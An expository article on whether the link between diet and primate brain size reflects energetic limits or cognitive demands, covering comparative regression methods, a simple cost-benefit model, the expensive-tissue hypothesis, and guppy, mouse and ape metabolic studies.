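# Energetic constraint and cognitive demand as explanations of the link between diet and brain size

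## The link between diet and brain size, and two ways to read it

Primate species that feed mainly on fruit (frugivores) tend to have larger brains for their body size than species that feed mainly on leaves (folivores). The pattern extends beyond primates. In *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022) cite large comparative studies of bats, rodents, insectivores (shrews, moles and their relatives) and lagomorphs (rabbits, hares and pikas) in which species that eat fruit or other animals have larger brains on average than species that graze or browse.

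The link between diet and brain size has two competing explanations. The first is that food supply acts as an energetic constraint, a limit or energy requirement that restricts how large a brain can evolve, whatever its benefits. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and fruit and meat yield more usable energy than leaves do, so an animal on a rich diet can support more brain tissue. The second is that getting food poses a cognitive demand, a problem that better cognition solves. Ripe fruit is seasonal, grows in scattered patches and often has a tough skin, so an animal that remembers where it grows and can open it will eat better. The demand then acts as a selection pressure, a feature of the environment that makes animals with one version of a trait leave more offspring than animals with another.

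Both explanations predict the same correlation between diet and brain size, but they differ on whether a larger brain was already advantageous before diet improved. Under the energetic explanation it was, and better food supplied the energy needed to grow and maintain one. Under the cognitive explanation, the advantage arose from the mental demands of obtaining the food.

### What brain tissue costs

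An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but accounts for 20–25% of its energy use at rest, roughly ten times what its weight alone would predict, according to Heldstab and colleagues. This share is extreme among mammals. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting metabolism at 3–4% in most mammals and about 8% in anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes). Physiologists usually compare species by basal metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses per unit of time when resting, fasting and not regulating its temperature. Most of the human figures are based on resting metabolic rate, a similar measure taken under less strict conditions. Most of the brain's energy goes to electrical signalling, and the largest part of that to synaptic transmission, the passing of signals from one neuron to the next.

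The brain's share of resting metabolic rate is far higher in children than in adults. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined existing PET scans, which track glucose uptake, with MRI scans to calculate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At birth the brain took 52.5% of resting metabolic rate in males and 59.8% in females. Its share peaked in childhood at about 66% in males and 65% in females, which is more than 40% of a child's total daily energy needs. The body grew most slowly at the ages when the brain used the most glucose. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* repeats older estimates of 87% for newborns and 44% for five-year-olds. The changes through childhood are therefore less certain than the adult figure, though every estimate gives the growing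 brain a larger share than the adult brain.

A brain also needs a constant supply of energy, and even a temporary failure of that supply can damage it permanently. Body fat can't fully replace the missing energy, because the ketones that the body makes from fat cover only about 60–70% of the brain's needs. Large brains also take longer to develop. Heldstab and colleagues describe larger-brained mammals and birds as growing more slowly, reproducing later and leaving longer gaps between births. Selection will sustain an evolutionary increase in brain size only if the benefits to survival or reproduction outweigh these disadvantages.

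### Measuring a brain against a body

Large animals have large brains, so a raw comparison between a gorilla and a lemur mostly reflects the size of the animals. Comparative biologists work instead with relative brain size: how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body mass. The expectation comes from a power law, brain = a × (body mass)^s. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

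log(brain) = log(a) + s × log(body mass)

A regression across many species estimates the intercept log(a) and the slope s. Species above the regression line have large brains for their body size, and those below it have small ones.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, fitted such a line to 128 primate species. Their measure of the brain was endocranial volume, the space inside the skull. With natural logarithms, volume in cubic centimetres and mass in grams, their line is

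ln(volume) = −1.30 + 0.59 × ln(mass)

The slope of 0.59 means that when body mass doubles, the expected brain grows by a factor of 2^0.59, or about 1.5.

The mouse lemur, for example, is one of the smallest primates and weighs 50 g. Its brain weighs a little under 2 g, according to DeCasien (2017), in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. If we round this to 2 g and assume that a gram of brain fills one cubic centimetre, its volume is 2 cubic centimetres, which has a natural logarithm of 0.69. The logarithm of 50 is 3.91, so the line gives −1.30 + 0.59 × 3.91 = 1.01, and e^1.01 is about 2.7 cubic centimetres. The deviation is 0.69 − 1.01 = −0.32. Since e^−0.32 is about 0.73, the mouse lemur's brain is about 27% smaller than expected for a primate of its weight.

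That figure depends on which species the mouse lemur is compared with. Grabowski and colleagues also fitted a line to 28 species of strepsirrhines (lemurs, lorises and their relatives) and tarsiers. The slope was the same, but the intercept was −1.47. This line predicts a brain of 2.3 cubic centimetres for the mouse lemur, and its actual brain is only about 13% smaller than that.

A deeper worry about the method is that it fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, examined 1,504 mammal species and found that, even after taking logarithms, brain size rises less steeply with body mass among heavier mammals. A straight line therefore makes the heaviest species look smaller-brained than they are. If the leaf-eaters in a sample are heavier than the fruit-eaters, this error could explain some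 of the leaf-eaters' apparent shortfall in brain size.

A deviation may also be weak evidence of selection on the brain itself. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, point out that the usual reading assumes that the scaling relationship is stable and that selection on brain size causes every departure from it. Neither assumption has to hold. On the primate line above, a lineage whose body mass halves while its brain stays the same size would gain 50% in relative brain size. Shrinking bodies probably do not explain the large brains of primates as a group, however. Venditti and colleagues reconstructed brain and body changes along the branches of the mammal tree and ruled them out as the main cause.

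### Why relatives need special treatment

An ordinary regression treats each species as independent evidence, but related species resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their present diet. Suppose one small-brained ancestral monkey began eating leaves and left twenty descendant species, all small-brained leaf-eaters. An ordinary regression would count twenty confirmations of a link between eating leaves and having a small brain, even though the combination evolved only once.

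Phylogenetic regression allows for this. In the standard version, phylogenetic generalised least squares, the researcher supplies a family tree of the species, and the lengths of its branches give a matrix V of expected resemblances. The more history two species share, the larger their entry in V. Where y is the vector of log brain sizes and X holds the predictors, such as body mass and diet, the estimated effects are

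β = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀV⁻¹y

A phylogenetic average gives close relatives less weight because their data partly duplicate each other. In a sample of three species, for example, two might be close relatives with an expected correlation of 0.9 and the third unrelated to either. An ordinary average gives the pair two-thirds of the weight. A phylogenetic average gives the pair 51%, barely more than the 49% it gives the third species.

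Most studies use the data to estimate how strongly to discount for shared ancestry. The estimate is a number called Pagel's λ, which scales the expected resemblances between species. If λ is zero, shared ancestry has no effect and the method reduces to ordinary regression. At one, species differ as if brain size had drifted at random along the branches of the tree. Powell, Isler and Barton, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, found values close to one in both of the primate datasets they analysed, so the correction matters considerably for primate brains.

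They also include body mass in the regression as a second predictor. The older method was to compute each species' deviation first and then regress the deviations on diet. Like Powell and colleagues, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, avoid this two-step method because ecological variables often vary with body mass, which biases the estimates.

Grabowski and colleagues object that the standard method implicitly assumes instant adaptation. It counts a lineage that began eating leaves recently the same as one that has eaten them for twenty million years, even though the newer leaf-eater may still be adapting.

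### The 2017 study of primate diets

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, applied these tools to diet with a much larger sample than earlier work. At the time, the leading explanation of primate brains was the social brain hypothesis, the idea that the difficulty of managing relationships in a group selects for a larger brain. The evidence for it was inconsistent. DeCasien's account of the project describes two earlier studies of mating systems, one of which found the largest relative brains in monogamous species and the other in species where several males and several females mate with one another. The two studies used different species, and both were presented as support for the hypothesis.

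The new analysis covered 144 species of apes, monkeys, lemurs and lorises, excluding humans. Earlier studies that reported an effect of diet used at most 45 species, according to a table by Grabowski and colleagues. DeCasien and colleagues compared leaf-eaters, fruit-eaters and omnivores (species that add animal protein to their diet). They tested diet against several measures of social life, including group size, mating system and whether animals live alone, in pairs or in groups. The regressions controlled for body size and shared ancestry.

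Diet predicted brain size, but the social measures did not. According to KPBS's *What Gave Some Primates Bigger Brains?* (2017), a radio report on the study, fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters after the controls. On a slope of 0.59, a leaf-eater would have to weigh about 46% more than a fruit-eater for their expected brain sizes to be equal. The report compares two South American monkeys that share the rain forest and live in groups of about ten. Howler monkeys spend the day eating leaves. Spider monkeys, which have larger brains, set out in small parties after sunrise to look for ripe fruit.

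Omnivores fell in between, with brains slightly larger than those of leaf-eaters and significantly smaller than those of fruit-eaters. This result surprised the researchers, and a simple energy explanation does not easily account for it, because insects and meat are also rich foods. DeCasien suggested that many omnivores, including lemurs and lorises, eat insects, which may be as abundant as leaves and easy to catch. That would favour the cognitive demand explanation. But the category "omnivore" does not measure how much energy an animal takes in, or how steadily, and an animal that eats energy-rich insects may still get little energy overall.

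The link between diet and brain size varies with the dataset and with how species are classified. Powell and colleagues repeated the analysis with two datasets. When they matched these to the same species and brain measurements, diet significantly predicted brain size in one but not the other. Diet also became significant when they counted as folivores only species with clear bodily adaptations for digesting leaves. Home range size, the area over which an animal travels, correlated with brain size more consistently. Fruit-eaters need larger ranges because fruit is patchy, and Powell and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the effects of diet and range size.

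In a study of 83 primate species, Chambers and colleagues found that the number of food types a species eats consistently predicted whole-brain size. For the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and learning, their model estimated smaller volumes in fruit-eaters than in leaf-eaters, the opposite of what one would expect. They attributed some of the disagreement between studies of brain regions to differences in method. The association looks firmer across the literature as a whole. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) pooled 44 published analyses and found a consistent relationship between diet and relative brain size. It seems fair to accept that the link exists and to treat 25% as one study's estimate of its size.

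### Permission and selection

The 2017 paper leaves both energy and cognitive demand open as explanations. Its abstract lists spatial memory, extractive foraging (getting at food inside shells, skins or bark) and "overcoming metabolic constraints" as ideas worth pursuing. DeCasien's own account also includes both. She says fruit is clumped in space and time and often needs extracting, but is also a better food that could help supply the energy for a larger brain. In the radio report, DeCasien talks about the strategies an animal needs to find and open fruit, while Stephen Montgomery, a Cambridge researcher on brain evolution who took no part in the study, says diet may matter because it relates directly to energy.

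*Diet drove brain and dental morphological coevolution in strepsirrhine primates* distinguishes two interpretations, one in which fruit-eating is a selective pressure and one in which it lifts a constraint. In this report, a change in diet "permits" a larger brain if a larger brain would already have been an advantage and the animal now has the energy to support it. A change in diet "selects for" a larger brain if it makes one more advantageous than before.

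An animal can fuel a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less elsewhere, as in the expensive-tissue hypothesis, where a smaller gut frees energy for the brain. Dunbar and Shultz argue that the cognitive demand comes from social life rather than food, and that diet only provides the energy to meet it.

A species might also have been able to take up fruit-eating because it already had a large brain. Heldstab and colleagues warn that most comparative methods establish only that two traits evolved together, so researchers risk mistaking the consequences of a large brain for its causes. Dunbar and Shultz (2017) similarly complain in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* that the hypotheses are causal but virtually all the evidence is correlational. Powell and colleagues accept that comparative analysis should in principle be able to distinguish a constraint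 from a selection pressure, but add that it remains unclear how to do so in practice.

### A model of the two readings

A small model, which nobody has fitted to data, illustrates why the correlation cannot show which explanation is right. The idea behind it is fairly common in the field. For example, in their guppy study *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) propose that vertebrate brains vary in size because the balance between energy demands and cognitive benefits sets a different optimum in different species.

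Let b be brain size in grams. Suppose the benefit of a brain, in units of fitness, is D·ln(b), where D stands for cognitive demand. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, so that each extra gram helps less than the one before. Suppose the cost is k·b, where k is the fitness an animal gives up to build and run one gram of brain. The net payoff is then

D·ln(b) − k·b

An extra gram brings a benefit of D/b and costs k. While D/b is greater than k, a larger brain pays, and once D/b drops below k it does not. The best size is where the two are equal:

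b = D/k

With D = 100 and k = 1, the best brain weighs 100 g. Suppose a related species has a brain of 125 g, matching the 25% difference in the 2017 study. Demand D may be 25% higher (125/1 = 125), or the energetic constraint k may be 20% lower (100/0.8 = 125). A 12% higher D combined with a k about 10% lower would give nearly the same brain size. Someone who measures only b can therefore work out the ratio of D to k, but not either value.

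The same ambiguity arises if the logarithm is replaced by any other curve with diminishing returns. If the benefit is D·f(b), where f is such a curve, the best size still depends on D and k only through their ratio. The curve does affect the percentages. With a square root, for instance, 12% more demand would be enough to enlarge the brain by 25%.

Demand (D) and energetic constraint (k) are not interchangeable in every respect, however. If D is zero, the payoff is −k·b, which is highest when the brain is as small as the animal can manage, and halving k doesn't change that. A lower k enlarges the brain only where a larger brain is useful, so an energetic explanation always requires some demand, but that demand doesn't have to differ between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters.

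So far, an animal with enough to gain from a larger brain can always supply the energy for it. But energy may also set a hard limit on brain size. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* describes brain size as presumably limited by an organism's ability to sustain the energy turnover needed to grow and maintain a brain, and gives unavoidable periods of scarcity as one source of the limit. We can represent this limit as a ceiling M, the largest brain that the energy supply can support. Brain size is then the smaller of D/k and M.

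Keep D/k at 100 g and compare a species whose ceiling is 80 g with one whose ceiling is 120 g.

| Starting ceiling M | Change | D/k afterwards | M afterwards | Brain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 g | none | 100 g | 80 g | 80 g |
| 80 g | M rises by 10 g | 100 g | 90 g | 90 g |
| 80 g | D rises by 10% | 110 g | 80 g | 80 g |
| 120 g | none | 100 g | 120 g | 100 g |
| 120 g | M rises by 10 g | 100 g | 130 g | 100 g |
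| 120 g | D rises by 10% | 110 g | 120 g | 110 g |

The species with the 80 g ceiling would benefit from a larger brain, since one more gram would bring a benefit of 1.25 and a drawback of 1, but it lacks the energy to fuel one. More food would let its brain grow, while a harder life in the forest would only widen the gap between the brain size it has and the size it could use. The species with the 120 g ceiling already has enough energy for a larger brain, but its brain stays at 100 g because the drawback of another gram would exceed the benefit. Its brain will grow only if cognitive demand rises or the drawback per gram falls.

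The factor that limits brain size can change in either species. If the first species' ceiling rises from 80 g to 130 g, its brain grows only to 100 g, because demand now limits it. If demand in the second species rises by 25%, D/k reaches 125 g, but the brain grows only to its ceiling of 120 g, because energy now limits it. Energy may therefore have limited brain size in one branch of the primates and demand in another, or each may have done so at different times in the same branch.

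Heldstab and colleagues defend the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that every species would benefit from as large a brain as possible but is strongly constrained by the need for a constant supply of energy. In the model's terms, D/k is above M for nearly every species, and differences in brain size mostly reflect differences in M. Their evidence includes lemurs that live in groups and have clearly smaller brains than monkeys, although they face similar social problems. If demand is similar, a lower M would produce this difference, but so would a higher cost per gram. Demand may also differ in ways that group living doesn't capture.

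A move from leaves to fruit is poor evidence of which case holds because it can change every factor at once. Fruit is harder to find, which raises D, and it is also richer, which may lower k, raise M or do both. Comparisons in which only one factor changes are more informative. If brains are larger when food becomes richer but no harder to get, energy was limiting their size. If they are larger when food becomes harder to get but no richer, demand was the limit. A brain that stays the same size when demand rises may have had no use for the extra tissue or no means of fuelling it, and only by changing the energy supply separately can we distinguish the two.

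## The view that smaller guts free energy for larger brains

Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the best-known energetic explanation in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis* (1995). A human brain weighs about a kilogram more than the brain of an average mammal of the same body weight, and it uses 14.6 watts rather than 3.0. Yet the human basal metabolic rate is about what one would predict for a mammal of that weight, so some other part of the body must use less energy than expected. Aiello and Wheeler argued that this part is the gut, and that only an animal with rich, easily digested food can manage with a small one.

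This view differs from the simpler idea that rich food supplies extra fuel. In *Brains and guts in human evolution*, a later restatement of the argument, Aiello points out that the simpler idea works only if large-brained animals eat as much rich food as other animals eat poor food. Human hunter-gatherers eat significantly less each day than other primates do, so the higher quality of their food may only make up for the smaller quantity.

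### The energy budget of a 65 kg human

The argument depends on how much of the body's energy each organ uses, which is the organ's weight multiplied by the energy that a kilogram of it uses. Aiello's figures are for a 65 kg man with a basal metabolic rate of 90.6 watts.

| Organ | Mass (kg) | Share of body mass | Energy use per kg (W) | Total energy use (W) | Share of basal metabolic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
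| Brain | 1.3 | 2.0% | 11.2 | 14.6 | 16.1% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 0.5% | 32.3 | 9.7 | 10.7% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 0.5% | 23.3 | 7.0 | 7.7% |
| Liver | 1.4 | 2.2% | 12.2 | 17.1 | 18.9% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 1.7% | 12.2 | 13.4 | 14.8% |
| *These five organs* | 4.4 | 6.8% | | 61.7 | 68.1% |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 41.5% | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.9% |
| Lungs | 0.6 | 0.9% | 6.7 | 4.0 | 4.4% |
| Skin | 5.0 | 7.7% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.7% |

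Five organs that make up less than 7% of the body's weight use more than two-thirds of its resting energy. The remaining 10 watts or so go to tissues the table leaves out, such as fat and bone. The brain's share in the table is lower than the 20–25% that Heldstab and colleagues give, and the table relies on organ measurements from 1971.

Aiello and Wheeler then asked how large each organ would be in a typical primate of 65 kg. They fitted lines like the one for brain size, using data from monkeys and apes. For the gut, with both masses in kilograms, the line is

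log₁₀(gut mass) = 0.853 × log₁₀(body mass) − 1.271

The line relating gut mass to body mass gives an expected gut of 1.88 kg at a body mass of 65 kg, and the human gut weighs about 60% of that. The corresponding line for the brain gives about 450 g, but the human brain weighs 1,300 g. Humans therefore have roughly 850 g more brain and 781 g less gut than expected. At 11.2 watts per kilogram, the extra brain tissue uses 9.5 watts, the same amount the missing gut tissue would have used at 12.2 watts per kilogram. The heart and kidneys are about as heavy as expected, and the liver is slightly lighter.

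The match is striking, but it comes from one species and could be a coincidence. The argument is incomplete without a reason why the gut in particular should shrink.

### Why the gut, and why rich food

Aiello identifies the gut as the source of the energy by ruling out other tissues. The heart has to be big enough to pump blood, and the kidneys big enough to concentrate urine. The liver stores and releases the glucose that the brain runs on, so a larger brain probably needs at least as much liver as a smaller one. Muscle uses only half a watt per kilogram, so to offset the larger brain's energy use, a human would have to replace 19 kg of it, 70% of the total, with tissue that uses no energy.

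Gut size can vary because it depends on diet as well as body size. Leaves are bulky and hard to digest, and animals that live on them need large guts with chambers where microbes ferment the food. Sugary fruit, oily seeds and meat need only a simple stomach and a fairly long small intestine. The lar gibbon spends more time eating fruit than leaves, while its close relative the siamang, a larger gibbon, spends more time eating leaves and has a larger gut for its size.

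Across 18 monkeys and apes, Aiello and Wheeler found a correlation of −0.69 between relative gut size and relative brain size. Howler monkeys had large guts and small brains, while capuchins had the reverse. Aiello and Wheeler did not correct the correlation for shared ancestry, although many of the species belong to a few families.

Aiello concludes that a primate can't have a relatively large brain without a high-quality diet, whatever selects for brain size. In her terms, diet is a "prime releaser", which permits a larger brain, but need not be a "prime mover", which selects for one. She allows that diet may have been both, since more complex foraging could also favour intelligence.

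Aiello finds some support in the fossil record. *Homo ergaster*, an early African human species, had a braincase of just over 800 cubic centimetres, about 70% larger than the average for the earlier australopithecines. It also had a barrel-shaped chest and a narrower pelvis, which would have left less room for a gut. Brain size then stayed roughly level until about 500,000 years ago. She takes this to mean that whatever selected for larger brains was specific to the earlier period, and suggests larger home ranges, larger groups and walking on two legs as possible causes. But guts do not fossilise, and because the changes in skull and trunk appear together, we can't tell from the bones whether the gut shrank before the brain grew.

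The hypothesis combines two claims that need separate tests. One is that animal lineages with larger brains will have smaller guts, and the other is that energy limits brain size. The second could be true without the first, because an animal might fuel a larger brain by using less energy for growth or movement, or by eating more. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, a study of toads, makes a similar distinction between the original brain–gut hypothesis and the broader expensive brain hypothesis. Researchers have also looked for trade-offs involving other tissues, and *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* lists studies of liver, muscle and testes.

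### Comparisons between species

The largest test of the trade-off in mammals found no sign of it. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared brain size and organ mass, relative to fat-free body mass, in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. Ana Navarrete spent more than two years dissecting fresh or frozen carcasses from zoos and museums, so the team had one consistent dataset instead of figures from scattered publications. Species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, or a smaller version of any other organ that uses a lot of energy.

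Karin Isler, who led the work, told Medical Xpress (2011) that it was extremely important to take fat into account. If two mammals have the same brain, the same gut and 10 kg of lean tissue, but one also carries 5 kg of fat, that animal's body mass is 50% higher. With a slope of 0.59 for the brain and Aiello's 0.853 for the gut, its expected brain size rises by 27% and its expected gut size by 41%. Its brain therefore looks 21% too small and its gut 29% too small. In a sample of fat and lean species, the fat ones will seem to have small brains and guts, and the lean ones large brains and guts. This false pattern could hide a real trade-off between the two organs. Removing the fat made such a trade-off easier to detect, but the study still did not find one.

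Fat also affects Aiello and Wheeler's calculation for humans. According to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?*, fat makes up 14–26% of a healthy adult human's body and 3–10% of a chimpanzee's or bonobo's. If the 65 kg man carries 20% fat and the primates behind the regression lines carried 6%, his 52 kg of lean tissue matches that of a typical primate weighing about 55 kg. For that weight the line predicts a gut of 1.64 kg. The human gut is about 0.54 kg lighter, which saves 6.6 watts. The brain's excess over its predicted weight rises to about 0.90 kg, and this extra tissue uses 10.1 watts. On these rough assumptions, the smaller gut saves about two-thirds of the energy the extra brain tissue uses, and the rest has to come from something else.

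Aiello and Wheeler replied to Navarrete and colleagues that they had set out to explain the human brain and had never offered a rule for all mammals. Their original paper had said that animals might meet the energy needs of a larger brain without reducing the gut. This is a fair answer to a test on shrews and deer, but a weaker defence of the primate evidence, because the negative correlation between brain and gut size across monkeys and apes was part of their case. When Navarrete and colleagues' 23 primates were taken alone, species with larger brains tended to have larger guts and hearts.

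The positive link between brain and gut size may be an error caused by mismeasured fat. Isler told National Geographic that many small-brained primates, such as lemurs, store fat in odd places like their tails. If the dissections missed some of it, the estimates of lean mass for those species would have been too high, making both their brains and their guts look too small. With only 23 species, a few such errors could matter. The primate result therefore does not support a trade-off, but it does not firmly exclude one.

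The study by Navarrete and colleagues counts heavily against the gut trade-off as a general rule in mammals, but it does not rule out an energy limit on brain size. Across the 100 mammals, species with larger brains had smaller fat stores. The team interprets large brains and fat as two ways of avoiding starvation, since an animal short of food can use its intelligence to find something else to eat or live off its fat until food returns. The relationship disappeared among the primates, and humans have both a large brain and a lot of fat. For human evolution, the team proposed a steadier food supply combined with using less energy for movement, growth and reproduction.

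In contrast to the findings in mammals, Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) found in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* that larger brains go with smaller guts among the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika, after allowing for shared ancestry and ecology. Larger-brained species also invested more in each offspring, through larger eggs and more parental care. Fish do not keep their bodies warm, so the brain and gut may use a different share of their energy than in a mammal. The trade-off can therefore occur in some lineages even though it is absent across mammals.

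Another test of the hypothesis compares diet directly with brain size, without considering the gut. If a rich diet permits a large brain by allowing a small gut, species with better diets should have larger brains. *Dietary quality and encephalization in platyrrhine primates* (Allen and Kay, 2012) tested this in the monkeys of Central and South America, a useful group because their relative brain sizes vary widely. After controlling for shared ancestry, it found no significant correlation between diet quality and relative brain size. The muriqui, a relative of the spider monkeys, was a clear exception to the hypothesis because it has a large brain but eats a low-quality diet with many leaves.

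Allen and Kay also reconstructed the diets of early members of the group and concluded that a fairly rich diet came before the increases in brain size. They infer that a change in diet probably did not release a constraint on the brain. But this order of events does not contradict Aiello, because a condition that permits brain growth can exist long before anything selects for it. In the D, k and M model, these monkeys would have had a ceiling above the brain size worth having, and their brains would have grown when demand rose. The muriqui is harder to reconcile with Aiello's position, because she holds that a rich diet is necessary. Allen and Kay did not measure guts, so their result bears on the energy limit but only indirectly on the gut trade-off.

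### Breeding for brains and for metabolism

Comparisons between living species can't show what happens to the rest of the body when a brain gets larger. *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports a breeding experiment designed to find out. A guppy's brain can be weighed only after death, so the researchers let pairs breed, killed the parents and weighed their brains. They then kept the offspring of parents with the largest and smallest brains relative to body length, which they used instead of body mass. They selected for larger brains in three separate populations, each starting with 75 pairs, and for smaller brains in three.

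After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9% larger than the small-brained lines, with no difference in adult body size. Guts in the large-brained lines were 8% smaller in females and 20% smaller in males. The large-brained fish also produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood, but large-brained females did better at a task that required learning to distinguish numbers of objects.

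A smaller gut ought to make it harder to feed a larger brain. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) tested whether fish compensate by eating more or digesting better. To measure feeding, they gave tanks of ten fish surplus pellets once a day for ten days and counted what was left. To measure digestion, they added an indigestible marker to the food, then compared the marker concentration and energy content of the food and the droppings. Neither measure differed significantly between the lines.

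These results are weak evidence that no difference exists. Large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 pellets each, 25% more than the 37.4 eaten by small-brained females, but the uncertainty on each average was about seven pellets. The digestion test needed so much material that the team had to pool droppings from 180 fish into 12 measurements. The two tests could have missed a moderate increase in appetite or digestive efficiency.

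The same study found that large-brained females grew more slowly than small-brained females over their first ten weeks and were significantly shorter in the sixth week. Males showed no such pattern, and after two years body size did not differ between the large- and small-brained fish of either sex. Even a temporary delay in growth could matter in the wild, where small fish are more vulnerable.

The guppy lines are the best evidence that a brain–gut trade-off can occur within a species. Guts shrank in replicated lines fed the same diet, so neither chance in a single population nor a difference in food easily explains the change. But they shrank because the experimenters selected for larger brains, so the result does not show that smaller guts or richer food cause brains to enlarge in nature. It even counts against one part of Aiello and Wheeler's argument, because the guts became smaller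 without any improvement in diet.

The fish evolved larger brains on the same feeding regime, so the energy supply did not fix their brain size at its starting value. Selection could move energy to the brain from guts, early growth and reproduction. An energy limit that an animal can loosen by having fewer offspring corresponds to k in the model rather than to M.

Aiello was cautious about the guppy experiment. She said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that species seem able to support large brains through various trade-offs, and she wanted similar work on mammals such as mice.

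A Polish group has since studied mice selected for metabolic rate rather than brain size. One line had been bred for many generations for a high basal metabolic rate and another for a low one. *Determinants of intra-specific variation in basal metabolic rate* reports a 40% difference in that rate between the lines. The small intestines of the high-metabolism mice were 13% heavier than those of the low-metabolism mice by the 19th generation and 34% heavier by the 31st.

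Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, compared these lines with unselected mice and with mice bred for a high peak metabolic rate while swimming. The high-metabolism mice had larger livers, hearts and kidneys, but their brains were not significantly larger. They still learned faster. In an automated cage, they were quicker to find the bottle with sugar water and to avoid a bitter one. They drank no more sugar water than the others and were no more active, so thirst and restlessness do not explain their success. Connections between neurons in slices of their hippocampus, a region that matters for memory, also strengthened more after repeated stimulation.

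Goncerzewicz and colleagues conclude that a larger gut can go with better learning and that a brain–gut trade-off need not be the first step towards greater intelligence. The high-metabolism mice had larger guts, but their brains were no smaller, as a fixed energy budget would require them to be. However, their budget was not fixed, because these mice take in more energy and their cages always contained food. A trade-off might still appear in animals that can't eat more. The researchers also note that they could not test whether better food would compensate for a smaller gut, because they kept all the mice on the same diet.

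The mice show that a higher turnover of energy does not by itself enlarge the brain. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* gives the brain's share of basal metabolic rate in mice as about 8%, so the 40% difference between the lines is several times what the whole brain uses, yet it did not produce a measurably heavier brain. This would be expected if nothing in the cages rewarded a larger brain, but the selection had also committed the additional energy to other organs. The mice learned better without a detectable change in brain weight, which complicates every study that uses brain size. Because there was only one high-metabolism and one low-metabolism line, chance changes in either population could explain some of the differences. Goncerzewicz and colleagues estimated how far the lines might have drifted apart by chance, and the difference in the strengthening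 of connections was well beyond that range.

### A larger energy budget

Aiello and Wheeler's puzzle depends on large-brained animals having ordinary metabolic rates, and later work has weakened this premise. Goncerzewicz and colleagues cite a 2006 comparison by Isler and van Schaik in which mammals with higher basal metabolic rates had larger brains. If some lineages fuel larger brains by using more energy overall, their other organs don't have to shrink.

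Pontzer and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, measured total daily energy use in humans, chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. They used water labelled with heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. Researchers use the difference between the two rates of loss to calculate how much carbon dioxide the animal has produced, and from that how much energy it has used over several days of normal life.

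Humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans, after adjustment for body size and physical activity. Much of the difference came from humans' higher basal metabolic rate. This conflicts less with Aiello and Wheeler than it may seem to, because they compared humans with an average mammal, while Pontzer and colleagues compared humans with their closest relatives. But the comparison with other apes is more relevant to what changed in human evolution.

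In Aiello's organ budget, the extra human brain tissue uses 9.5 watts, or about 196 kcal a day. The 400 kcal difference between humans and chimpanzees would cover this twice over, leaving energy for the faster reproduction that also distinguishes humans from other apes. A smaller gut may have contributed, but by these figures it wasn't necessary.

The finding makes a gut trade-off less necessary to explain large human brains, and it fits the idea that an energy limit rose during human evolution. It does not show that the limit had constrained brain size. If larger brains helped people get more food, energy use could have risen after brains grew. A comparison of living species cannot show which change came first, and only one of the five species has a human-sized brain.

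Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, tried to calculate the limit directly. They asked how many hours a day a primate would have to feed on raw food to support a given body and brain. The calculation has three parts:

- The body needs 70 × M^0.75 kcal a day, where M is its mass in kilograms. This is a standard formula for the basal metabolic rate of mammals.
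- The brain needs 6 kcal a day for every billion neurons, whatever the species.
- An hour's feeding brings in an amount of energy that rises with roughly the square root of body mass, a relationship estimated from wild primates.

A 70 kg human with 86 billion neurons needs about 2,210 kcal a day, 1,690 for the body and 516 for the brain. A primate of that weight takes in about 237 kcal per hour of feeding, so it would have to feed for 9.3 hours a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel regard about eight hours as close to the practical limit. If the same animal had 28 billion neurons, about as many as a chimpanzee, it would need 7.9 hours.

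The body's energy needs rise faster with mass than hourly energy intake does, so a heavier primate has less feeding time left to meet its brain's energy needs. The authors use this to explain why gorillas, the largest primates, do not have the largest brains. They suggest that human ancestors overcame this limit by cooking, which softens food and increases the energy it yields, probably at the time of *Homo erectus*.

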